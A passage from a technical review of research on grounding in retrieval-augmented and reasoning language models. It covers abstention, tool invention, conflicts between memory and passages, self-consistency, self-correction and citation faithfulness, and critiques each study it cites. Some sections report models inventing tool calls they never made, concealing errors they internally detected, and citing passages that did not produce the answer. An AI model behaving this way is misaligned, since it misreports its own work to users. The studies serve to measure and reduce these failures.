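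Raising s1.1's reasoning budget from 512 to 4,096 tokens made it more accurate on answerable questions but no better at abstaining, and sometimes worse. Its reasoning traces contained expressions of doubt, but its final answers were still definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models internally detect that a problem has no solution but often don't indicate this in their answers. This suggests that some of these failures occur after the model has detected that a question is unanswerable, when it turns its reasoning into an answer.

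Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training reward makes reasoning models worse at abstaining. An outcome reward for mathematics favours a definite answer, and if every practice question has such an answer, the model never gains anything by abstaining. In Tülu 3, an open series of models, abstention did get worse at the stage that introduced such a reward.

These results fit the DeclineCraft figures without retrieval, but AbstentionBench mainly compares models before and after reasoning training, whereas DeclineCraft turns thinking on and off in models already trained to reason. AbstentionBench's automatic judge agreed with people on only 88% of a sample, so small differences between models mean little. The reasoning models it tested date from early 2025. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped both these models and the ordinary ones.

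### Models that invent a missing tool

A model can also invent evidence by falsely claiming to have looked something up. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, studied this with 296 tools, such as one that gives the current time in a named place. They asked models questions that required a particular tool, but gave them either no tools or only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The table shows the percentage of cases in which models invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

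| Comparison | No tool | Irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B → 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 34.8 → 74.3 | 54.7 → 78.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off → on | 4.1 → 5.4 | 36.2 → 56.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off → on | 5.1 → 8.8 | 46.6 → 50.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after tool training, without → with a thinking step | 41.4 → 90.2 | 63.6 → 100.0 |

The last row is the most informative because both versions of the model were trained on the same data with the same reward. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B invented a tool 34.8% of the time when it had none. Training raised this rate only to 41.4% when the model called tools directly, but to 90.2% when it had to think first. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, without tools, also made the model invent tools more often.

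Yin and colleagues conclude that the reasoning step is most closely associated with the increase. However, the version that thought first also learned the task much better, with a reward of 0.45 compared with 0.28. The other version might also have invented more tools if it had learned as much. Switching thinking on also has a much smaller effect than training. For Qwen3-8B with no tools, it adds about four failures out of 296.

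In the test with an irrelevant tool, the prompt may also have encouraged reasoning models to make a call, because it told them to think and then "conduct function calling".

*The Reasoning Trap* is a good reason to test search agents for invented searches, but weak evidence about how reasoning models read what a search returns. Whether a tool or a passage is missing, the model lacks what it needs and should say so. If outcome rewards teach it to always produce something, that habit could affect both cases. But thinking made Qwen3-8B misuse irrelevant tools more often in *The Reasoning Trap*, while in DeclineCraft it made the same model much better at recognising that its passages lacked the answer. One difference is that a passage gives the model text to check the question against, while an empty list of tools does not.

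Telling the trained model not to use tools it had not received lowered its rate of invention only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Training it on pairs of honest and dishonest replies lowered the rate to 55.8% but also lowered its reward on ordinary tool tasks from 0.45 to 0.34.

### How researchers create a conflict with memory

To test what happens when a passage contradicts a model's memory, researchers must first find out what is in that memory. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) started with questions that had at least two published answers. They counted an answer as part of the model's memory only if the model gave it under every wording of the question and rejected the alternative.

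They then paired each belief with a supporting passage, a plausible passage that contradicts it, and an implausible one that a language model wrote. For example, a model might believe that debris from an asteroid impact carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. A plausible passage would attribute the grooves to Mars's gravity, and an implausible one to a dance party.

Sun and colleagues tested the same conflicts in several tasks. When models only had to copy a sentence from the passage, the conflict hardly mattered. When they had to answer from the passage alone, all did worse if it contradicted their beliefs. GPT-5.2's accuracy was about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with supporting ones.

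The opposite problem appeared when models were told to ignore the passage and answer from memory. GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% with a supporting passage, 71.8% with an implausible contradiction and 33.7% with a plausible one. The scoring counts every changed answer as a mistake. But the plausible alternatives are real published answers to disputed questions, so changing an answer could be reasonable, even though it breaks the instruction.

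Conflicts also affect the LLM judges that many groundedness scores depend on. One passage made several false claims, including that motor oil relieves toothache, and a model repeated its advice. The judge, GPT-4o, marked the answer wrong because the advice was dangerous, although the task was to follow the passage.

### When a model follows the passage

Earlier studies disagreed sharply about whether models follow passages or memory. According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), models kept their own answer about 47% of the time in a 2021 study by Longpre and colleagues, but followed the passage about 96% of the time in a later study by Xie and colleagues. Longpre's team had swapped one name for another in an existing text, which often left clues that something was wrong. Xie's team used passages that a model had written to support the false answer.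 This difference supports the earlier caution that the results of substitution tests depend on how believable the edits are.

Jeripity Venkata tested 450 factual questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. For one question, the document gives the wrong director for an obscure film. The first column below gives the percentage of cases in which a model followed a false document shown alone. For the second column, the model had given its own answer earlier in the conversation. For the last, which covers only 100 of the questions, the prompt included an instruction to use the model's own knowledge and a warning that the document might contain errors.

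| Model | Document alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 70.8 |

When told to use only the document, all five models followed the document every time. This instruction made a bigger difference than anything else in the study. A sentence in the prompt can therefore largely determine whether strong models rely on a suspicious passage, and a retrieval system told to answer only from its documents has little protection against a false one.

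Models were less likely to change their answers about popular subjects. After GPT-5.5 had given its own answer, it switched to the document's answer 94.6% of the time for obscure subjects and 71.0% for popular ones.

Without a document, the models answered 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so the document often contradicted a wrong answer or a guess. Following the document in those cases doesn't show that the models relied on it too much. But GPT-5.5 also followed the document for 98% of the questions it had answered correctly, even when the prompt reminded it of its earlier answer.

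The number of passages also matters. Jeripity Venkata cites a 2022 study by Chen, Zhang and Choi in which models that received 50 to 100 passages gave a memorised answer less than 3.6% of the time. That study used older models and a different set-up, so the figure is a better guide to the likely direction of the effect than to its size today.

Fouilhé and colleagues gave 31 models false statements about capitals and other facts, and found that rephrasing the question could change a model's reliance on memory by up to 95 percentage points. In the Ministral family, ordinary chat training increased reliance on memory by 20.9 points on average compared with the base models, while reasoning training reduced it by 5.0. Because they limited answers to ten tokens, this comparison shows the effects of training, not of reasoning before an answer.

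### Whether thinking makes models more critical

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) compared the same models with thinking on and off, which neither Sun and colleagues nor Jeripity Venkata did. Three Claude models and one Qwen model judged how far to trust a source. All four gave sources with impossible statistics nearly the same score as sources with valid ones, and thinking did not help. Thinking did make three of them slightly more responsive to whether a source described its methods plausibly. For Qwen, the effect of a plausible description grew from 0.11 to 0.24.

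This is surprising because a reasoning trace should make it easier to spot an impossible number. The paper concludes that the weakness exists before reasoning begins. The models may never have started the check, in which case prompting them to check could work better than having them reason longer.

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) also includes models that reason by default and controls within the same model. In its reference condition, all eight models followed the contradicting document at least 95% of the time, so thinking could hardly increase their reliance on it. Conflicts in which models are divided, such as those over well-known facts after the model has already given its own answer, would better test the effect of thinking.

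Users need to know when a document contradicts what the model knows, whichever answer the model picks. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) found that the most common failure was silent adoption, in which the model follows the document and never mentions a conflict. Gemini and two open models noted the conflict in their reasoning traces much more often than in the explanation they gave the user, while Claude did the opposite. Many chat products hide the trace by default, so a warning that appears only there is of little use. Models that pointed out the conflict were also more likely to keep their own answer, so users are probably least likely to hear about it when the model has switched to the document's answer.

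### Passages that contradict one another

When passages disagree, even a model that relies entirely on them must choose between them or report both sides. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, built 5,781 examples of such contradictions, some explicit and others apparent only after several steps of inference. The seven models they tested often failed to resolve the contradictions, although the models' internal activity showed signs that they had detected them.

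The models favoured whichever evidence came first, which was a major obstacle. In a retrieval system, a reranker usually decides the order of the passages, so it may determine which side of a factual dispute the model favours without anyone noticing. Yang and colleagues reduced the problem by adjusting the models' internal activity so that they took in more of the evidence, which improved accuracy and produced more balanced summaries.

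Sun and colleagues also gave models two passages, one that agreed with the model's belief and one that contradicted it. A good answer had to report both views. GPT-5.2 scored 59.7 out of 100 when the contradicting passage was plausible and 66.6 when it was not. It did no better than some much smaller models, including the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, which scored 60.2 and 67.1.

### Training a model to choose between memory and passage

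In *Parameters vs. Context*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose TRACE, a training method that teaches a model when to trust its passages. They first ask the model a question without passages to see what it remembers. The model then answers with passages for up to five rounds, while a stronger model criticises its answers and a third model decides when to stop.

This debate produces correct and incorrect answers, including cases where the model starts out right and then changes its mind. Huang and colleagues label each question according to whether memory, the passages or both support the correct answer. They then train the model to make correct answers more likely and incorrect ones less likely. Leaving out weights and averages, the main loss for each pair is

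L = −log p(y⁺) − λ log(1 − p(y⁻)),

where p(y⁺) and p(y⁻) are the probabilities of each token in the correct and incorrect answers, and λ sets how strongly to suppress the incorrect one. A further term discourages the model from stopping halfway through an answer, as when it writes "First" instead of "First Lady of the United States". The debate takes place only during training, so the finished model answers directly.

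The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers for Qwen2.5-7B. The correct and wrong passages accompany single-hop questions.

| Passages | No retrieval | Ordinary RAG prompt | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 31.7 | 74.4 | 86.9 |
| Wrong | 32.3 | 11.3 | 37.5 |
| Contradicting one another | 29.7 | 59.5 | 90.6 |

TRACE made the model much better at resisting wrong passages without making it distrust correct ones. But better judgement explains less of this improvement than TRACE's name implies. Accuracy with wrong passages was 32.1% without the term that encourages complete answers, about what the model scored from memory alone, but still 37.0% without the debate. The debate helped more on multi-hop questions.

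The gain on contradictory passages is large, but those passages come from the same benchmark as the correct and wrong ones, so the model may have learned to recognise how that benchmark alters its texts. On HotpotQA, where the difficulty comes from distracting passages rather than planted errors, TRACE did worse than a rival method based on reinforcement learning.

TRACE also leaves out every question that neither memory nor the passages can answer, so the model practises choosing a source but never practises abstaining. Penalising short and empty answers could even make abstention less likely, though Huang and colleagues did not test this. A model trained this way might handle a false claim about copper horse armor well, yet still make up a number when the wiki doesn't give one.

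## Can a reasoning model detect its own inconsistencies?

Reasoning models can often detect mistakes in their own reasoning, especially in maths and logic, where they can redo a step and compare the results. They do much worse with facts, because rereading their own text gives them no new evidence. On one set of trivia questions, turning thinking on changed 11.7% of answers from wrong to right, but it also changed 7.5% from right to wrong. Checks tend to work better when they use something outside the model, such as a retrieved passage or a second model.

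### Four kinds of inconsistency

Suppose a model is asked where the director of *Inception* was born and is given passages showing that Christopher Nolan directed the film and was born in London. Its output could be inconsistent in four ways.

| Inconsistency | Example | Check that can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Between steps of the trace | The trace names Nolan as the director, then later treats Spielberg as the director | Read the trace step by step |
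| Between trace and answer | The trace settles on London, but the answer is Cincinnati | Compare the end of the trace with the answer |
| Between repeated answers | In ten runs, the answer is London six times and Cincinnati four times | Ask the question several times |
| Between answer and source | The answer is Manchester, but the passage gives London | Compare the answer with the passage |

Only the last check uses the passage. If the model has wrongly learned that Nolan was born in Manchester, it may write this in its trace, answer "Manchester", and do the same in every run, which would pass the first three checks. Groundedness checkers such as FaithJudge would catch the error, but they would also accept "London" after a trace that contradicts itself. A step in the trace can also conflict with the source, as in the Samuel Sachs case.

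### When nine answers out of ten agree

Self-consistency sampling has a model answer the same question several times, with some randomness, and takes the most common answer. The idea is that correct reasoning tends to lead to the same answer while mistakes vary. Many error detectors also treat the level of agreement among the answers as a measure of confidence.

Suppose a tenant asks how much notice their lease requires, and the retrieved lease says 60 days. The model answers ten times, giving 30 days nine times and 60 days once. A 30-day notice period is common in leases, and the model presumably learned it in training. The vote returns 30 days with 90% agreement. An entailment model that compared each answer with the lease would reject the nine 30-day answers and accept the 60-day answer.

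Researchers often measure the spread of answers with semantic entropy. They group answers that mean the same thing and calculate

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. For the lease, H is about 0.33, compared with 0.69 for an even split between two answers and 2.30 for ten different ones. The low value makes the answer look reliable. Drawing more samples wouldn't help either, because it would only make the majority for 30 days more certain.

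*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied an even stricter case, in which a model's usual answer is wrong and 15 further samples all agree with it. The models answered trivia and science questions with no passages supplied. As models grew larger, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, but these fully consistent errors did not. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 at detecting the varying errors and 0.36 to 0.54 at detecting the consistent ones.

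That second result follows almost directly from the definition, because entropy is zero when all the samples agree, so no correct answer can look more reliable. But it shows how much a detector's score depends on which errors a test contains.

### Whether more samples make traces more faithful

Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, tested whether drawing more samples also improves process faithfulness. Four models answered 100 grade-school maths problems from GSM8K, with one, five or twenty samples per problem. Each model also answered without any working. A trace counted as faithful if its answer differed from the one given without working, since the reasoning then seemed to have changed the answer.

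| Model | Accuracy (%) with 1 / 5 / 20 samples | Share of traces counted as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78 / 90 / 86 | 0.54 / 0.51 / 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78 / 74.3 / 74.3 | 0.27 / 0.89 / 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98 / 99 / 98 | 0.44 / 0.48 / 0.54 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81 / 86 / 83 | 0.26 / 0.21 / 0.22 |

The data are too weak to support Mehta's conclusion that the effect depends on the model, or the suggestion that Claude overthinks. The faithfulness score is an average over traces, so drawing more traces from the same model with the same settings should not change its expected value. Claude's jump from 0.27 to 0.89 therefore probably comes from something else in the experiment, such as how the program read the answers. A score of 74.3% is also impossible on 100 problems unless some results are missing.

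The test is also a crude measure of process faithfulness. A trace counts as unfaithful if the model really works through a sum but could have got the same answer without writing anything, while a trace that introduces a careless error and so changes the answer counts as faithful. GPT-5.2's gain in accuracy with five samples was statistically significant, but the study gives no good reason to think that sampling makes traces describe the process more accurately.

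### Repeated flaws and answers that do not match the trace

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, looked for two signs of inconsistency in wrong answers. In flaw repetition, a model keeps returning to the same faulty idea in different words, sometimes until it runs out of space. One model, asked what a character in *House of the Dragon* said about fear, kept rewriting the same invented quotation and never answered. In a trace-answer mismatch, the answer does not follow from the trace. A model asked to name the founder of the Red Hot Peppers settled hesitantly on Freddie Keppard in its trace but answered Fred Hager.

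The study compared three ways of training a reasoning model: examples of long reasoning followed by reinforcement learning, reinforcement learning alone, and examples alone, which usually come from a stronger model. The table shows how often each problem appeared in wrong answers to two sets of factual questions, SimpleQA and TriviaQA.

| Model | Training | Flaw repetition (%), SimpleQA / TriviaQA | Mismatch (%), SimpleQA / TriviaQA |
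|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | Examples, then reinforcement learning | 5.6 / 5.8 | 1.0 / 1.0 |
| DeepMath-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 17.8 / 14.7 | 4.6 / 4.3 |
| Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | Examples only | 9.7 / 17.9 | 1.0 / 1.7 |

The model trained with both stages did best, and the one trained with reinforcement learning alone produced the most mismatches. This could be because an outcome reward scores only the final answer, not the trace. But the paper tests only one model per method, and DeepMath-Zero has 7 billion parameters while GLM has 32 billion, so size or training data could explain some of the difference. The paper also gives the distilled model's size as 7 billion in one place and 32 billion in another.

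Mismatches between the reasoning trace and the answer were rare in all three models. A program that compared the two would have caught at most about one in twenty wrong answers, because the rest matched a mistaken trace. The questions came without passages, so the rates may differ in a retrieval system.

Training also affected how well agreement between samples predicted accuracy. Yao and colleagues asked each TriviaQA question ten times and measured the average gap between the level of agreement and the share of correct answers. The gap was 0.120 for GLM, compared with 0.146 for the base model without reasoning, and 0.156 for DeepMath-Zero, 0.042 more than for its base model. Agreement among 90% of samples is therefore stronger evidence of a correct answer from some reasoning models than from others.

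### Inserting mistakes into a trace

Researchers often alter reasoning traces to test process faithfulness, and the same method can show whether a model notices a mistake. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open reasoning models on 1,157 maths, science and logic problems that all nine had already solved. They cut each trace at one of five points, changed it, and let the same model continue eight times. Under their main measure, a model had recovered if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer.

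Three of the seven changes were meant to mislead the model, by adding a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, or the start of a trace on an unrelated topic. Two added noise, either random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The last two were harmless in principle. One added a correct step written by another model, and the other rephrased the trace without changing its meaning.

Most models recovered nearly every time. In one problem, the inserted "fact" was a false rule about multiplying two-digit numbers by nine. The model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the equation in the problem. Even after five wrong steps with some reasoning between them, the strongest models recovered over 99% of the time.

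Recovery made the traces longer, sometimes much longer. The table shows the average change in length for three of the models on the maths problems.

| Change | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | QwQ-32B | Phi-4-reasoning-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong step | +9% | +16% | +390% |
| Invented fact | +15% | +18% | +392% |
| Wikipedia paragraph | +124% | +167% | +625% |
| Rephrased trace | −60% | −44% | +331% |

An irrelevant paragraph disrupted reasoning far more than a wrong step did. Phi's traces grew by about 400% even after a correct step from another model, so its figures provide little evidence about error detection.

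Recovery was less reliable when the change came early or the model was small. On maths problems, the rephrasing did the most damage, even though it kept the meaning. Von Recum and colleagues attribute this to the loss of expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check", which normally appear in about 15% of sentences. The rephrasing removed many of them, and the models continued in the same confident style. Only about 8% of their next sentences expressed doubt, most models stopped sooner, and they made more errors. In science and logic, the random characters and Wikipedia text did more harm than the rephrasing.

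These results probably overstate how well models catch their own mistakes. The models could already solve every problem, and a different model wrote the false steps. A maths problem also stays in the prompt, so the model can work it out again. In a retrieval system, the model would have to go back to the passages, but Shan and colleagues found that models counting records answered from their own list rather than from the original text.

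### Checking an answer without outside help

In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues found that language models often failed to improve their reasoning when asked to correct themselves without feedback. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, note that some earlier successes had relied on telling the model whether its answer was right. Later work found that models could fix a mistake when shown where it was, but had trouble finding the first wrong step themselves.

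Reasoning models are better than ordinary models at finding errors. In tests by von Recum and colleagues, GPT-4 located the first error in 17% of bracket-matching problems and 35% of word-sorting problems, compared with 89% and 64% for o3. Two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B allow a fairer comparison. The thinking version scored 38% on bracket matching and 51% on word sorting, while the ordinary version scored 15% and 3%. On multistep arithmetic, however, both scored about 76%.

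Stav and colleagues asked five newer models to review and revise their answers. One task, SAT, is to find true or false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. A solution is hard to find but easy to check. Another task, Humanity's Last Exam, consists of expert-level questions, here in multiple-choice form. The table gives the share of all answers that revision corrected or made wrong.

| Model | SAT: fixed / broken (%) | Humanity's Last Exam: fixed / broken (%) |
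|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 32.5 / 2.1 | 9.0 / 6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9 / 0.0 | 11.0 / 8.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.5 / 0.4 | 15.0 / 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 22.6 / 0.4 | 15.5 / 8.5 |
| Gemini Pro (3 for SAT, 2.5 for the exam) | 3.0 / 0.0 | 10.6 / 9.3 |

Revision helped on both tasks, so the blanket claim that models can't correct themselves is out of date. Revision was much safer, though, when the model could check its answer against explicit conditions. On the exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave up 27% of its initially correct answers. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with solving the problem a second time, so part of the gain may come from the extra attempt.

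Checking whether a passage supports an answer is more like SAT than the exam, because the model is given the evidence. This suggests self-checks could work fairly well for groundedness, though this study did not test retrieval.

Models may also be less critical of their own writing. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often fail to correct an error in their own output but fix the same error when it appears to come from someone else. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), 14 open models did this 64.5% of the time on average, and adding the word "Wait" reduced the rate by 89.3%. When von Recum and colleagues added "Wait" after their changes, recovery on logic problems usually improved by only a few points. Reasoning models already express doubt without prompting, which left less room for improvement.

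Repeated self-checking also has drawbacks. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models judged their own answers with 70% to 87% accuracy over successive rounds of correction. With more rounds, they caught more of the wrong answers but became less able to recognise the right ones. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that longer self-correction was associated with lower accuracy in small models.

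### When thinking overturns a right answer

A reasoning trace can also change the answer a model would have given without one. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, compared Qwen3 models with thinking off and on and counted how often answers changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter model, as percentages of all questions. The first three sets contain factual questions asked without passages.

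| Question set | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| NQ-Open | 9.4 | 8.1 | 1.3 |
| PopQA | 7.1 | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 6.0 | 0.9 | 5.1 |

Thinking overturned about a fifth of the answers that had been right without it on NQ-Open, compared with about 1% on maths problems. The pattern was similar for the 32-billion-parameter model, which lost 7.6% and gained 9.6% on NQ-Open.

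When asked which country administers Christmas Island, the model correctly answered Australia with thinking off, but with thinking on it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom. Wang and colleagues found that traces like this often contained phrases such as "But wait" and "Hmm, not sure", the same expressions of doubt that helped models recover in maths. Doubt prompts a model to reconsider, but it only helps if the model can find out which answer is right.

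Some of these changes would have happened anyway because the answers are sampled randomly, and Wang and colleagues did not measure how often two runs in the same mode disagree. If a model has a 50% chance of getting a question right in either mode, it will go from right to wrong a quarter of the time by luck. The net gains are therefore more reliable than the separate counts.

Wang and colleagues also trained models on groups of eight answers, six with thinking and two without. A reasoning trace that leads to a wrong answer when the model would have been right without thinking scores below the group's average, so training discourages it. The 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six sets of factual questions rose from 27.6% to 29.6%, compared with 27.9% after ordinary reinforcement learning with thinking on.

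### Checking against passages or with a second model

Retrieval gives a model evidence that it can't get by rereading its own trace. *SoK* (2026), a review of agentic retrieval systems, describes the usual procedure. The system drafts an answer, splits it into claims, searches for evidence on each one, revises the draft, and adds citations. This roughly doubles the response time, and it can't correct a claim if the collection lacks the relevant fact. The model may attach irrelevant evidence to a claim just to satisfy the required format.

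By the time a draft is finished, one mistake may have led to others. *CheckRLM* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a model asked to find a film director's date of birth. The model names the wrong director, Jim Abrahams, and then gives a date of birth based on that name. A check at the end corrects the name but leaves the date unchanged.

CheckRLM instead checks the reasoning trace one paragraph at a time. A second model picks out the factual claims relevant to the question, and the system searches for each claim and for the original question. The second model then corrects only the words that conflict with the retrieved documents, and the reasoning model continues from the corrected paragraph. If the documents are irrelevant, the paragraph should stay unchanged.

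Xu and colleagues report that this substantially outperformed existing methods at lower cost. But it depends on the retrieved documents being right, since a false passage could make the system replace a correct step with an error.

*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) compared an external check with self-criticism more directly. Its checker tests claims against databases and the laws of physics. When the model criticised its own work without these tools, it did not improve, so the benefit came from the outside information. Databases cover far fewer claims than ordinary text, but they show definitively whether a claim is correct and provide the correct value.

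A second model can help detect errors even without any documents. Tan and colleagues found that different models rarely make the same consistent errors. For example, Llama 3.1 70B shared only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's. They therefore had a second model read the first model's answer and trained a small classifier, called a probe, on the second model's internal activity. Combining this probe with one on the first model improved detection of consistent errors in every test. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, the score rose from 0.79 to 0.87. When the models judged whether their own answers were true, they scored between 0.53 and 0.75.

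In the lease example, a second model checking the answer might also assume that notice periods are 30 days, since both models probably learned from similar text. Comparing the answer with the lease is the safer check.

### From a signal of error to a correction

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) divides self-correction into detecting that an answer is wrong, locating the mistake, and fixing it. A model that succeeds at one stage may still fail at the next. In the paper's tests of older models, GPT-3.5 detected 82% of its errors and a Claude model only 10%, yet both corrected their errors more often than a stronger DeepSeek model did.

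In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict from a model's internal activity whether its reasoning on a maths problem would end in a wrong answer. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the probe scored 0.95 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.85 for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Yet Qwen2.5-3B expressed almost as much confidence in its wrong answers (an average of 4.55 out of 5) as in its right ones (4.87).

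The probe could detect errors after the first step with a score of 0.79, while a classifier that used only the words of that step scored 0.59. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model detects its errors but conceals them. This conclusion is too strong, because the text classifier mostly counted words, and a careful reader might have detected more errors from the same text.

The probe may also be detecting hard problems rather than faulty reasoning. To test this, the researchers compared right and wrong traces for the same problem. Wrong traces generally got higher error scores in the ordinary models, but only 13 to 24 problems per model had both right and wrong traces. For the reasoning model, the scores did not clearly differ.

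The researchers then tried to use the signal to improve the answers. Shifting the model's internal activity away from the "error" direction raised accuracy by at most four points. Using the probe to pick the best of 12 traces gave Qwen2.5-3B 62% accuracy, compared with 75% for a majority vote. At least one of the 12 traces was right for 88% of the problems. Having the model retry every problem lowered accuracy from 60% to 57%, and having it retry only the problems it had got wrong raised accuracy by one point.

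That last result is the most informative because the model had a perfect signal of error and still couldn't use it. Knowing an answer is wrong doesn't supply the missing step or fact. Similarly, models were better at detecting contradictions in their passages than at resolving them. The tests used small models and about 100 problems, however, and larger models may make better use of a second attempt.

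*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training a model to check its own solutions made it much better at detecting and correcting errors as it reasoned, while training it only to produce solutions barely helped.

A signal can also be useful even if the model gets no better at fixing mistakes. A system could decline to answer when the signal is strong, or send the answer to a separate checker. Similarly, the chemistry system retrieves facts only when its checker flags a problem. This used fewer resources than retrieving facts for every question and gave more accurate results.

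## Did the cited passage produce the answer?

The answer usually came from one of the retrieved passages, at least in the small models researchers have tested most. When they changed a fact in the passages, 84% to 99% of the answers they could classify changed with it. But a citation is weak evidence of which passage the answer came from. Copying four words of an answer into another passage moved up to 15% of one small model's citations. Most of the models tested also attached citations to facts from memory about as often as to facts from the passages. There is still little direct evidence on whether reasoning models do better.

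### Planting words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues designed a test of whether a model cites a passage for its content or just because it contains the right words. It has four steps:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and cites them.
2. The researchers take a short statement that the model gave a citation for, such as "Emperor penguin", and add it to the end of a different passage.
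3. The model answers the same question again with the altered passage in its input.
4. The researchers check whether the model now cites the altered passage for that statement.

The words "Emperor penguin" alone don't support any claim about penguins. If the model cites a passage just because it contains those words, the researchers take this as a sign of post-rationalization.

They ran the test on Command R+ with questions from Natural Questions and planted the words in three kinds of passage.

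| Passage that received the words | How often the model cited it |
|---|---|
| A random passage | 12% (116 of 936) |
| A passage the model judged relevant but did not cite | 57% |
| A passage the model had cited for something else | 55% |

Part of the gap between random and relevant passages probably arises because Command R+ first predicts which documents are relevant, and this step presumably filters out many random ones.

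The claim in the paper's summary that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness is too strong. Command R+ can attach several citations to one statement, so it may have cited the altered passage alongside the original one. The test also has no control measuring how often the model would have cited these passages with nothing planted in them. Wallat and colleagues call the test preliminary and ask for control settings in later work.

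### Adding a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control. They ran each question with and without the planted words and calculated

attributable rate = P(cite given planting) − P(cite in control).

The first term is how often the model cites the altered passage for the statement. The second is how often it cites the same passage when the planted words are absent. The difference is the share of citations that the planted words caused.

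The researchers used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model without a thinking mode. The model had to end every sentence with exactly one citation, so it could not cite the altered passage and the original together. The researchers copied from each sentence the four consecutive words with the most letters.

In one case, the researchers asked the model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model correctly answered Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, an article about Ledger that mentions the role. Passage 4 was a plot summary of a Batman television episode in which Batman tells Robin to look out for the Joker. The researchers added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of passage 4 and asked again. The model gave the same answer but now cited passage 4, although the article about Ledger was still in its input.

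The control rate is zero, and finding it required no extra run. Without the four added words, the input is identical to the original, and Khan and Bhuyan had turned off random sampling, so the model repeats its original answer, which did not cite passage 4. The whole planted rate therefore counts as attributable.

The control matters much more when the words are added to a passage that the model already cites for another sentence. On Natural Questions, the researchers picked passages the model already cited, so counting a citation anywhere in the answer gives a control rate of 100% (69 of 69). The model cited the altered passage in 58 of the 69 cases, or 84%. The attributable rate is therefore about −16 points, so the 84% is not evidence of post-rationalization. When the researchers counted only citations attached to the copied statement, the control rate fell to zero and the attributable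 rate was 13%.

This shows that a raw rate is easy to misread, but it doesn't necessarily invalidate the 55% that Wallat and colleagues found for such passages, because they meant to count citations for the particular statement.

For their main measure, Khan and Bhuyan planted words in retrieved passages that the model had not cited. The attributable rate was 14.0% on Natural Questions, 9.1% on QAMPARI and 14.8% on HAGRID, which all use Wikipedia, and 2.9% on RAGTruth, which uses other web pages. They summarise the Wikipedia results as one unfaithful citation in seven, but the QAMPARI rate is closer to one in eleven. They don't know why the RAGTruth rate is so much lower. A rate from one dataset can't represent a model's behaviour in general.

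When they replaced an uncited passage with one from a different question and planted the words there, the rates were somewhat lower, between 2.1% and 10.8%. Without the planted words, the four models cited these passages in only 17 of 7,625 cases. So the lack of a control probably did little to inflate the 12% that Wallat and colleagues found for random passages.

### What a moved citation shows

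A moved citation shows that the model's choice of citation depends on wording, but not that the model ignored the original passage. In the Heath Ledger case, the model may have read the answer in the article about Ledger both times and then picked a citation by matching words, or it may have recalled the answer both times. Both runs gave the same answer, so the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

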